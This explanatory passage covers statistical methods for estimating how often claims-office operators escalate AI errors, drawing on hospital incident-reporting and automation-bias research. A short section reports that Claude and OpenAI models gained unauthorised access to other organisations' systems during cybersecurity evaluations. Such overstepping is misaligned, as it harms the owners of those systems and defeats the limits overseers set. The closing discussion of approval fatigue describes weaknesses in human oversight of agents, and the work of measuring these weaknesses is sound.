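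A fairer comparison treats the counts in both years as uncertain. If the rate had not changed, each of the 7 escalations would have been equally likely to occur in either year. The chance that at most 1 of them would occur in the second year is (1 + 7) ÷ 128, or 0.0625. This is a one-sided test for a decrease; testing for a change in either direction would double the figure to 0.125.

A fall from 6 to 2 is weak evidence that the escalation rate changed, since the same method gives a probability of 37 ÷ 256, or about 0.14. The calculation must also account for any change in exposure. If the office had made only 60,000 decisions in the second year, each escalation would have had a one-in-three chance of occurring in that year, and the probability of a fall from 6 to 1 would rise to about 0.26.

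The board could also miss a real change. If operators became half as likely to report and the average dropped from 6 escalations a year to 3, the count would still be 2 or more in about four years out of five, and the board might see nothing unusual. It should therefore not wait for a conventional level of statistical significance, such as 0.05, before asking questions, and a fall from 6 to 1 is reason enough to call a few team leaders.

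### Charts for rare events

Comparing whole years is also slow. Factories and hospitals use control charts, which plot results over time and mark limits that chance alone should rarely cross. These limits are traditionally set three standard deviations above and below the average. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, so with an average of 6 escalations a year, the lower limit would be 6 − 3 × 2.45, which is below zero. A year with no escalations would not cross it, although the chance of one is only about 1 in 400. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* gives meaningless limits like this as one reason not to use traditional charts for rare events.

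When events are few, a better chart plots the gap between one event and the next. When the gap is counted in cases, this is called a g chart. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* gives an example from anaesthesia, which counts the cases between failures to meet a standard. The g chart showed a trend that did not appear when the same data were plotted as monthly percentages, partly because its count does not restart each month.

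In the claims office, the average gap is 20,000 decisions, or about 61 days. If the rate is steady, the chance that a gap will exceed a given length is:

**chance of a longer gap = e^(−length ÷ average gap)**

About 5% of gaps between escalations will exceed 60,000 decisions (half a year's work), and 1% will exceed 92,000 (roughly nine months'). If the board investigates whenever a gap reaches 60,000 decisions, it can expect a false alarm about once every three years. If the true rate halved, the alarm would come after a little over a year on average. With a limit of 92,000, the board would have fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real fall in the rate.

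A g chart gets a new point only when the next event happens, so it would not show that operators had stopped escalating altogether. This matters less for hospitals, which usually chart infections or mistakes, where a long gap is a good sign. For escalations, the claims board has to watch the current, unfinished gap as well as the completed ones.

Short gaps between escalations deserve attention when they cluster. At the usual rate, the chance of three or more escalations in a given month is about 1.4%, so a month like that may point to a new fault. Measuring gaps in days is easier to explain to a board than measuring them in decisions, but decisions are the safer unit in an office with busy and quiet seasons.

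Either chart needs a baseline, which takes a long time to establish when events are rare. An example in *The SQUIRE (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence) guidelines* uses 39 bloodstream infections from nearly three years to set the baseline for a g chart. *How to Display Results for Rare Events* (Walberg and Brustad, 2019) describes a Norwegian hospital group that estimates the average from a moving window of 30 observations. The claims office would need five years to collect 30 escalations, and its AI system would probably have changed by then, so the office should treat its early limits as provisional.

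### Comparing teams of unequal size

Small teams produce the highest and lowest rates by chance, so ranking teams by rate would mostly reflect luck. Suppose a team of 10 sends one escalation in a year and a team of 60 sends none. Neither result is unusual, even though the small team's rate is 25 per 100,000, five times the office average. At the average rate, a team of 10 has an 18% chance of sending at least one escalation in a year. A team of 60 would send 1.2 on average and has a 30% chance of sending none.

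A funnel plot shows this by marking each team as a point, with its number of decisions on the horizontal axis and its rate on the vertical. A horizontal line marks the office's average, and curved limits above and below it show how far chance is likely to move the rate of a team of a given size. The limits narrow as teams get larger, forming a funnel. *Do expanded seven-day NHS services improve clinical outcomes?* uses limits of 95% and 99.8% to compare English hospital trusts. With 30 teams, the 95% limits would flag one or two by chance even if all the teams had the same underlying rate, so the 99.8% limits are better for deciding where to investigate.

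Escalations in the claims office are too rare for this method to work well. A count of zero would fall below the 95% limits only if a team made at least about 74,000 decisions a year, the work of roughly 184 operators. The office could pool several years of data or plot a more common event. If operators correct small underpayments in 1% of decisions, a team of 10 would make about 40 corrections a year, with 95% limits of roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. For a team of 60, the limits would be about 0.9% to 1.1%. A correction rate of 0.8% would therefore be within the limits for the small team but below them for the large one.

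These limits assume that teams differ only by chance. If many teams fall outside them, the teams probably do different work. Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion and can widen the limits to allow for it, which can have a large effect. In *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, several of 41 hospitals fell outside the original limits, but only two remained outside after the correction. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* advises analysts to look first for what explains the excess variation and to correct for it only as a last resort. That seems right for the claims office, where widening the limits could hide a team whose manager discourages reports. The office should first separate motor claims from injury claims, for example, and see whether the differences disappear.

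A point inside the funnel plot's limits does not show that a team is escalating problems as it should, either. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* found signs of systematic differences among Dutch intensive care units whose results fell inside the limits.

### Companion measures

With 6 escalations a year, the board can read every one, and the details may tell it more than the rate.

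The office should split the time from event to report at the points where its deadlines start and end: when the operator notices the problem, when the team leader hears of it and when the board receives the report. A long delay before anyone notices suggests that errors are hard to see, while a long delay afterwards suggests reluctance or a backlog. Delays also make recent periods look better than they are. If problems typically take three months to come to light, a count by date of event will always show few problems in the latest quarter. The office should record the dates of both the event and the report, and treat recent figures as incomplete.

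The mix of severe and minor reports gives some indication of what people consider worth reporting. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed nearly 5.9 million reports from English acute hospitals. Staff judged that 70.3% of the incidents had caused no harm and 0.9% had caused severe harm or death. If the claims board received only severe cases, minor ones might not be reaching it. The same might be true if minor reports fell while severe ones held steady, although a software update that fixed only minor errors would also produce that pattern.

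The share of operators who have ever reported a problem is hard to interpret because it depends on how often they meet one. In the healthy office, 300 operators share 8 reportable problems a year, so the average operator would meet one about every 37 years. Nearly all of them could have good reporting habits and still never have reported anything. In the troubled office, with 240 problems a year, the average operator would meet one about every 15 months, so a long-serving operator who had never reported anything would be more of a concern. The share also rises with length of service, so the office should compare people with similar experience or count only those who reported in the past 12 months. It should also check which teams the reports come from, since six reports all from one team would mean something different from six spread across the office.

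The office needs to know who reported to calculate these figures. Howell and colleagues found the reporter's job type in only 16% of records, because the form did not require it. Where reports are anonymous, the office can use a staff survey to estimate the figures. England's health service already asks staff whether they have reported an incident in the past month.

### When a series breaks

Escalation rates can be compared over time only while the work stays roughly the same. A new version of the AI model may make fewer errors, or different ones that operators have not learned to recognise. The California DMV now asks for the software version on its permit forms so that it can track risks by version, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). The claims office should record the version with every decision and mark each update on its charts. But if the supplier updates the model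 every quarter, each version will produce only about 1.5 escalations on average, and more than a fifth of versions will produce none by chance. The office would have to judge individual versions by more frequent events, such as corrections.

Hurried operators check less, so a busy year can lower the escalation rate while more errors get through. The mix of claims can have an even larger effect. Suppose the office decides 100,000 simple claims and 20,000 complex ones, and the board receives 2 escalations about the simple claims and 4 about the complex ones. If the next year brings 60,000 of each, the same rates would produce about 13 escalations. The count would more than double even though neither the system nor the operators had changed. Reporting separate rates for simple and complex claims would keep readers from mistaking the new mix for a change in the system or the operators.

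A new or changed reporting system can cause a break in the data. English acute hospitals sent 66,931 incident reports between 2003 and 2005, when the national database was new, and more than a million in 2013 alone. Howell and colleagues attribute the growth to wider use of the system and greater willingness to report. An office that introduces a new form or widens its criteria should expect a similar but smaller jump. If possible, it should run the old and new methods side by side for a few months to estimate how much of the change comes from the method.

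## Counting the problems that nobody escalated

To estimate the capture rate, the board needs to know roughly how many problems never reached it. Its staff could re-examine a random sample of files, search the records for signs that someone should have reported a problem, or compare two incomplete lists of problems.

### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, the board's staff draw a sample of, say, 1,500 from the year's closed files that nobody escalated. Reviewers from outside the claims teams decide each file afresh and apply the office's written rule to any difference. Every file must have the same chance of selection, so team leaders cannot choose which ones to submit. Reviewers should also reach their own decision before they see the AI system's recommendation, because seeing it first would expose them to the same automation bias as the operators.

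If the reviewers find no reportable problems, the board can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 0.2% of decisions contain one. In 120,000 decisions a year, that limit is 240 problems, the troubled office's total, so a clean audit of this size only just rules out the troubled office. An office with 60 problems a year, 54 of them never escalated, would have a clean audit about half the time. To bring the limit down to 8 problems a year, the healthy office's total, reviewers would have to examine 45,000 files and find no problems.

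Suppose instead that the reviewers find 3 problems. Each file in the sample stands for 80 in the office, so the estimate is 240 unescalated problems a year. The exact 95% Poisson interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which gives a range of roughly 50 to 700 a year.

This range is wide, but at either end of it the board is missing most of the problems it should hear about. With 6 escalations, the capture rate would be about 0.11 if 50 problems went unescalated and below 0.01 if 700 did, compared with 0.77 at the healthy office. Three confirmed problems are therefore enough to answer the board's main question.

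At half an hour per file, the audit takes 750 hours. An audit ten times larger would find about 30 problems in the troubled office and narrow the range to roughly 160 to 340, but it would take more than four people working for a year.

The office can find more problems with the same number of audits by sampling some kinds of claim more heavily. Suppose 180 of the 240 problems arise in the 20,000 complex claims and 60 in the 100,000 simple ones. An audit of 1,000 complex files and 500 simple ones would find about 9 problems in the complex files, compared with 3 in an ordinary sample of 1,500. Analysts then have to weight the results, because each problem found in a complex file represents 20 and each one found in a simple file represents 200. Since one problem found in a simple file would add 200 to the estimate, the board would get a more precise estimate for complex claims at the expense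 of precision for simple ones.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers miss errors too, and they sometimes see errors that are not there. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they survey a disease with an imperfect test, and they use this correction:

**true frequency = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

The detection rate is the share of real problems that reviewers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of files without problems that they flag. If reviewers flag 3 files in 1,500, detect 75% of problems and never raise a false alarm, correcting for the problems they miss raises the estimated frequency from 0.2% to 0.27%, or from 240 problems a year to 320. The limit after a clean audit rises in the same proportion.

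False alarms can matter more than missed problems. If reviewers wrongly flag 1 in every 1,000 files that have no problem, they will produce an average of 1.5 false alarms in a sample of 1,500, about half of the files they flagged. The corrected frequency is then 0.13%, or 160 problems a year.

A second reviewer can check the 3 flagged files in an afternoon and remove most false alarms. Missed problems are harder to deal with because they could be in any of the other 1,497 files. The office could plant errors to estimate the detection rate, or ask a second reviewer to repeat part of the audit without seeing the first reviewer's answers. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and two reviewers with the same training may overlook the same things. No reviewer can detect an error that left no trace in the file, such as a claimant's letter that the system never attached.

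### Searching records for signs of a problem

Most files in a random audit contain no problems. The trigger method saves time by having reviewers read only files with a trigger, which is a sign that something may have gone wrong. In the claims office, triggers could include a refusal that the office later reversed, a second payment on a closed claim or a letter from a lawyer. Reviewers decide which of these files contain a reportable problem and check whether anyone reported it.

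Suppose a search of the troubled office's files flags 2,400 and reviewers confirm 96 problems. A random audit of 2,400 files would find only about 5 problems. But the search misses the office's other 144 problems because they left no trigger, so 96 is a minimum. To estimate the total, the office would also need to audit a random sample of the unflagged files.

The choice of triggers also affects the measured capture rate. Operators in the troubled office notice 60 problems, of which 6 reach the board. If the office searched only for corrections that operators had made, it would find only problems that somebody had noticed, and the capture rate would seem to be about 10%, four times its real value.

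The best-known use of this method on a national scale comes from HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department. For HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), investigators began with a random sample of 780 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. All had left hospital in October 2008. The first stage of the review looked for three signs of harm:

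- a diagnosis that the patient did not have on admission
- evidence of possible harm in the medical record, which nurses read
- a return to hospital within 30 days

Physicians then reviewed the 420 cases with at least one sign and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The investigators asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured these events. The hospitals answered for 293 events, and their systems had captured 40 of them, or 14%. Staff had reported 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

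The 14% could be too low, because hospitals had to trace reports from two years earlier and may have lost some or been reluctant to release them. It could also be too high, because physicians did not review cases without a sign of harm, and staff may have been even less likely to report harm in those. HHS OIG counted any harm from medical care, including side effects that nobody could have prevented, so the 14% is not a share of errors.

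That difference between harm and error seems to explain part of the low figure. Hospital administrators judged that staff had probably not seen 62% of all the events as reportable, often because there was no visible mistake or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or thought a colleague would report them. Staff had reported every patient fall, as hospitals train them to do, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. None of the 34 hospitals the investigators interviewed kept a list of events that staff had to report.

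Even if staff had reported every event of the kinds they usually reported, the capture rate would have risen only to 38%, so clearer criteria were needed as well. But this analysis relies on administrators' opinions about what their staff had thought, so it is weak evidence of how many events staff failed to notice and how many they noticed but did not report.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) reports that record review found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and that hospitals responded about 266 of these events. The hospitals had captured 94 of the 266, or 35%, and had not captured 49%. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that it was unclear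 whether they had captured the remaining 16%, so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%.

The change since 2012 does not show that staff became more willing to report, although HHS OIG treats it as a sign of improvement. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that the newer figure counts events in "other surveillance systems" as well as in incident reports. Fierce Healthcare says that hospitals most often found the captured events through record reviews (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%). The 2012 figure also included some specialised systems, such as infection logs, so the two definitions overlap, but much of the gain may have come from hospitals searching better for events.

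Neither investigation found that hospitals were more likely to capture serious harm than temporary harm, so the claims board should not assume, by analogy with workplace injuries, that the problems it never hears about are mostly trivial.

Hospitals also failed to pass some captured events on to the authorities. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 captured events in 2018 to an outside body, but they reported 5. They had to report 8 events to their state and reported 1. Two of the other 7 contributed to a patient's death. The real figures may be slightly better, because HHS OIG counted an event as unreported when the hospital did not know whether it had reported it. Some hospitals had misread the criteria. One did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

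### Nurses who did not call for help

In the inspector general's studies, physicians had to judge whether each patient had suffered harm. In some other hospital cases, the criteria are numbers on a chart. Many hospitals have a rapid-response team, a group of emergency or intensive-care specialists who come to a ward when a patient's condition worsens. Under written rules, ward staff must call the team when a patient has certain vital signs, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90. Researchers can compare the charts with the calls.

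The team treats the patient and does not investigate the ward, so such a call is not an escalation in the full sense. Like the claims operator, however, the nurse must choose whether to alert someone else once a written threshold has been crossed.

*Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* (Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues, 2015) examined the complete hospital stays of 206 patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The hospital's chart set three levels of response, depending on how abnormal a reading was. Staff could record an exemption if a reading was acceptable for a particular patient.

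| Who should have been called | Readings that met the criteria | Exempted | Not exempted | No call followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency team | 285 | 120 | 165 | 66 (40%) |
| The patient's own medical team | 825 | 314 | 511 | 331 (65%) |
| Senior ward nurse | 2,330 | 624 | 1,706 | 1,323 (78%) |

Across all three levels, staff made no call after 72% of the readings that should have led to one. They called more reliably when the danger was greater, but their response also varied between signs at the same level. They called the emergency team for every unexempted heart rate above 140, but failed to call for 65% of unexempted oxygen readings below 90%.

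These percentages count readings, and one very ill patient can produce dozens. Only 30 of the 206 patients, or 15%, had an emergency-level reading that should have led to a call and did not. Some nurses may also have asked for help without writing it down. But the percentages leave out the exempted readings. If those are included, only 99 of the 285 emergency-level readings led to a call. Many exemptions were probably sensible, but they show how an organisation can raise its apparent reporting rate without receiving any more reports. If managers in the claims office could exempt types of claim from the reporting rule, the board would need to count the exemptions too.

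A reading on a chart does not prove that the person who took it recognised what it meant. *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?* (2012) examined recognition separately in four Melbourne hospitals with 570 beds. A survey found that 4% of patients were unstable, or about 23 people if every bed was occupied. Of these, 42% did not get an appropriate response, although 69% of staff recognised that their patient met the criteria and 76% were quite or very concerned. The numbers are small, but they suggest that many of these failures happened after someone had noticed the problem. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019), a review of 31 studies, reports that in just over half of missed calls, staff believed they had the situation under control.

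Difonzo also reports that delayed or missed calls affected between 21% and 57% of patients who met the criteria. Some of this variation probably reflects real differences between hospitals, but the rate also depends heavily on which cases researchers start with. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, started with 285 calls to the team at a Portuguese hospital and found that staff had failed to act on the criteria in 22% of them. Starting with calls excluded patients for whom nobody ever called.

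Sampling only bad outcomes creates the opposite bias. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* cites an analysis of 144 serious events at one hospital, such as cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths. Staff had fully followed the protocol in only 12 of them. But a prompt call can prevent a cardiac arrest, so many cases in which staff called promptly would never have entered the sample. The claims office would make the same mistake if it estimated its capture rate from lawsuits alone.

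The trigger method can also make an organisation with good records look worse. In one of the studies that Difonzo reviews, staff on wards with automated monitoring recorded patients' breathing rates far more often than staff on ordinary wards (75% against 17%), but they also had more failures to call (81% against 53%). They may have responded less well, but researchers can detect a missed call only if someone has recorded the reading that should have prompted it. An office that logs every correction will likewise seem to have more unreported problems than one that logs none.

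Finally, a trigger may be a false alarm. Relias Media's *Threshold Vital Sign Abnormalities as Triggers for Rapid Response Activation* describes a study that found most calls would be unnecessary if hospitals relied on vital signs alone. Some nurses who did not call were therefore probably right about the patient, even though they broke the rule. For the same reason, the claims office needs a reviewer to confirm each flagged file before counting it as a problem.

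### Comparing two incomplete lists

Ecologists count animals with a method called capture-recapture. To count fish, for example, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and check what share is marked. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

An office can do the same with two lists of problems. In the troubled office, operators report 12 problems to their team leaders in a year, and the office upholds 40 complaints that reveal reportable problems. Two problems appear on both lists. Complaints therefore picked up 2 of the 12 problems that operators reported, or one in six. If they also picked up one in six of all problems, there must be six times 40, or 240. The general formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, is:

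**estimated total = first list × second list ÷ matches**

With few matches, this formula tends to give too high a total, and with none it gives no answer at all. Chapman's version corrects for this:

**estimated total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (matches + 1) − 1**

Here Chapman's version gives 13 × 41 ÷ 3 − 1, or about 177. It can underestimate slightly when both lists are short. If the office had 240 problems and the method's assumptions held, Chapman's estimates would average about 220 over many years.

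The estimate depends more on the number of matches than on the formula. With 1 match instead of 2, Lincoln-Petersen would give 480 and Chapman about 266. With 3, they would give 160 and about 132. The 95% confidence interval for the total with 2 matches is about 85 to 1,900, much wider than the audit's 50 to 700. The advantage of capture-recapture is that it takes little work, because the office already has both lists.

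Its assumptions are also harder to satisfy than those of a random audit. Both lists must cover the same period and use the same criteria, so the office has to remove complaints that do not reveal a reportable problem. Staff must match the entries correctly. If they missed that a complaint and an operator's report concerned the same file, they would count 1 match instead of 2 and double the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

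The most difficult assumption is independence, which means that a problem's presence on one list must not make it more or less likely to be on the other. Errors obvious enough for both the operator and the claimant to spot produce extra matches, which make the estimated total too low. The same happens if team leaders ask operators to file a report after every upheld complaint. If such links raised the matches from 2 to 4, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would fall from 240 to 120.

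Other links reduce the number of matches, which makes the estimate too high. When an operator corrects a payment before it goes out, the claimant has nothing to complain about, so a problem on the operators' list is less likely to appear among the complaints.

Both biases can occur at once. Operators in the troubled office catch 40 of the 60 problems they notice before the claimant loses money. If the same proportion holds for their 12 reports, 8 concern near misses that no claimant could have complained about, so the 2 matches must come from the other 4. If the board compared only problems that cost claimants money, it would estimate 4 × 40 ÷ 2, or 80 such problems, when the office has 200. With so few matches, chance could explain an error this large, but so could obvious mistakes that both operators and claimants spot. The board could not know that the original estimate of 240 was correct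 only because the two errors cancelled out.

A third list, such as the results of a trigger search, would let analysts estimate some of these links if there were enough matches. A random audit would be independent of the operators' reports by design, but a sample of 1,500 from all the office's files would include, on average, only 0.15 of the 12 files that operators reported. Some problems may also have no chance of appearing on either list. For example, few claimants complain about being overpaid, so an overpayment that operators cannot recognise will be missing from both lists and from the estimate. For the claims office, capture-recapture is best used as a rough check on an audit.

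### AI incidents found by looking back

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic searched records of its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three serious incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic says it began looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an incident database with an AI-generated summary, dates them to between April and July. If that is right, the earliest happened three to four months before the disclosure. The delay alone does not show whether staff had failed to notice the incidents or someone had withheld or stopped a report.

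Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found 6 that were affected. A random audit would have been the wrong method here, because a sample of 1,500 runs would have missed all 6 about 94% of the time. When a problem is rare but very serious, it is better to search every record for signs of it, although such a search is unlikely to find kinds of problem that nobody thought to look for.

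The claims office could look back in the same way whenever an escalation reveals a new fault. Suppose an operator reports that the system misreads a clause about flood damage. The office could search every file it decided with that version of the software. If it found 50 files with the same error, and operators had corrected 20 of them without telling anyone, the board would know that operators had noticed the fault at least 20 times before anyone reported it.

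## What automation-bias research shows about noticing AI errors

Operators in the troubled claims office notice only 60 of the 240 reportable problems that occur in a year. They could miss the other 180 without being lazy or badly trained. Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s and have found it in students, airline pilots and doctors.

An operator in the claims office makes a commission error by following the system's recommendation to approve a refusal that the policy does not support. The operator makes an omission error if the system overlooks a claimant's letter about further damage and the operator does not look for such a letter because the system did not mention one. An audit that only checked whether each recommendation fitted the facts the system had listed would find the first error but not the second.

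### People with an aid check less

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether a computer that watches for problems makes people worse at spotting them. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half with a computerised aid and half with only the flight instruments. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and it was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Some students with the aid also followed its recommendations when the instruments contradicted them.

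Both groups could see the same instruments, so the aid must have changed how often the students looked at them or how much they trusted them. However, the students had little experience of flying and were using a simple simulator, with no passengers to protect.

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares performance on identical events with and without an aid, and attributes the omission errors to the aid rather than to general carelessness. It also found that the aid modestly improved performance on events where it worked properly, so removing an aid can do more harm than good. In the troubled office, about 200 AI errors a year cost claimants money. If the same operators made a serious mistake in 1 of every 300 claims when they worked alone, they would make 400 a year. The office would then be better off with the system, even though its operators notice only a quarter of the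 system's errors, as long as they added few errors of their own.

Professional pilots make these mistakes too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation failed. Afterwards, the pilots tended to remember warning signs that had not been there. If claims operators do the same, they will overstate in surveys how often they checked the policy before approving a payment. The office would learn more from software logs of which documents they opened.

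### Workload, reliability and effort

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and attributes the results to attention. People monitor automation poorly when they also have manual tasks to do, because those tasks compete for their attention. The review found this problem in experts as well as beginners. A claims operator who also answers the phone will probably check fewer recommendations than one who does not, even if both have the same skill and the same attitude to AI.

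People made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Rare errors are harder to spot partly because people have little reason to keep checking a system that is nearly always right.

This makes a falling escalation count even harder to interpret. Suppose an update to the claims system cuts reportable problems from 240 a year to 60, and operators respond by checking less, so that the noticing rate falls from 0.25 to 0.1. They would notice 6 problems a year instead of 60. With the same reporting and forwarding rates, the board would receive an average of 0.6 escalations a year instead of 6, and would hear of only 1 problem in 100. Because escalations would have fallen by 90% and problems by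 75%, the board would be right to think that the system had improved but would overestimate by how much.

People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Some of them may have seen the error and decided that it was not worth fixing. In the claims office, a one-click approval button beside a ten-minute rejection form would have the same effect, and nobody could tell from the office's records whether an operator had missed an error or had seen it and avoided the form.

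Instructions can narrow attention too. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan. In another study, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when they were asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

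Shin's own experiments found a similar effect in AI models. Four models read 64 invented radiology cases, each with a nodule and a second, dangerous finding. The models reported the second finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. Other language models judged the answers, and no doctors took part. Still, if a claims system answers only the question it receives and operators look only at what it mentions, they will also miss the facts it leaves out.

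### Doctors with wrong advice from AI

Most of the founding studies used simple alarms and monitors. Noticing a language model's errors is a different task because the model gives fluent reasons for wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and judge its answers. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

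Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The 14 points are an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the difference in those would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the difference would be larger still among those who read the advice. But the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so some of the difference comes from the help that group got, not from harm done by the flawed advice.

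Other experiments have compared wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but wrong support made them significantly less accurate than having no support. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in mammogram reading. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

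| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-cancer assessments with only about 20 participants, also found that doctors with more training were much less susceptible to wrong suggestions. Less experienced people also have more to gain from advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased answers removed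 much of the gain. It is reasonable for a beginner to rely on such a system, because its advice will usually be better than the beginner's own guess.

The claims board cannot use the noticing rates from these studies. The suggestions were wrong in half of the cases in the Pakistani trial and in 30% of the later mammograms, while only 1 recommendation in 500 is seriously wrong in the troubled office. Operators who see so few errors may be less alert than the doctors were. But mistakes could also be easier for them to catch, because they have the claimant's full file and researchers did not pick the errors to seem plausible.

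It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to machines. Shin cites a study in which doctors given inaccurate advice about chest X-rays performed about 40% worse than those given accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human colleague. If operators defer to any confident source, a warning about AI will not be enough to make them check.

### Military cadets and the public

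Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, which was wrong in some rounds, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied whether participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

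In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The totals behind those percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

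Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public did so about equally often in both cases. Neither group responded very differently to AI and human advisers.

Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study cannot establish this. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, they knew more about AI than the public did, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public. They were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice. The public identified 52%, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores but may not fully remove this difference.

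The experiment could detect only commission errors, because participants always made their own identification first and could correct it only if a recommendation followed. It therefore provides little evidence about the omission errors operators make when a system gives no recommendation.

### Approving the work of AI agents

AI agents carry out many steps on their own, so operators have much more to check than a single recommendation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that frequent requests for permission cause "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving steps but stop paying close attention. An agent can also produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes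 its tests. The paper bases its argument on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when something looked wrong.

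Neither figure measures how often users notice errors. People interrupt an agent when it makes a mistake, but also when they change their minds or want to add information, and they can approve a request without reading it. To measure noticing, researchers would need to know which actions were wrong and count how many of them users stopped. Nobody besides the user and the agent learns of an interruption unless the user reports it.

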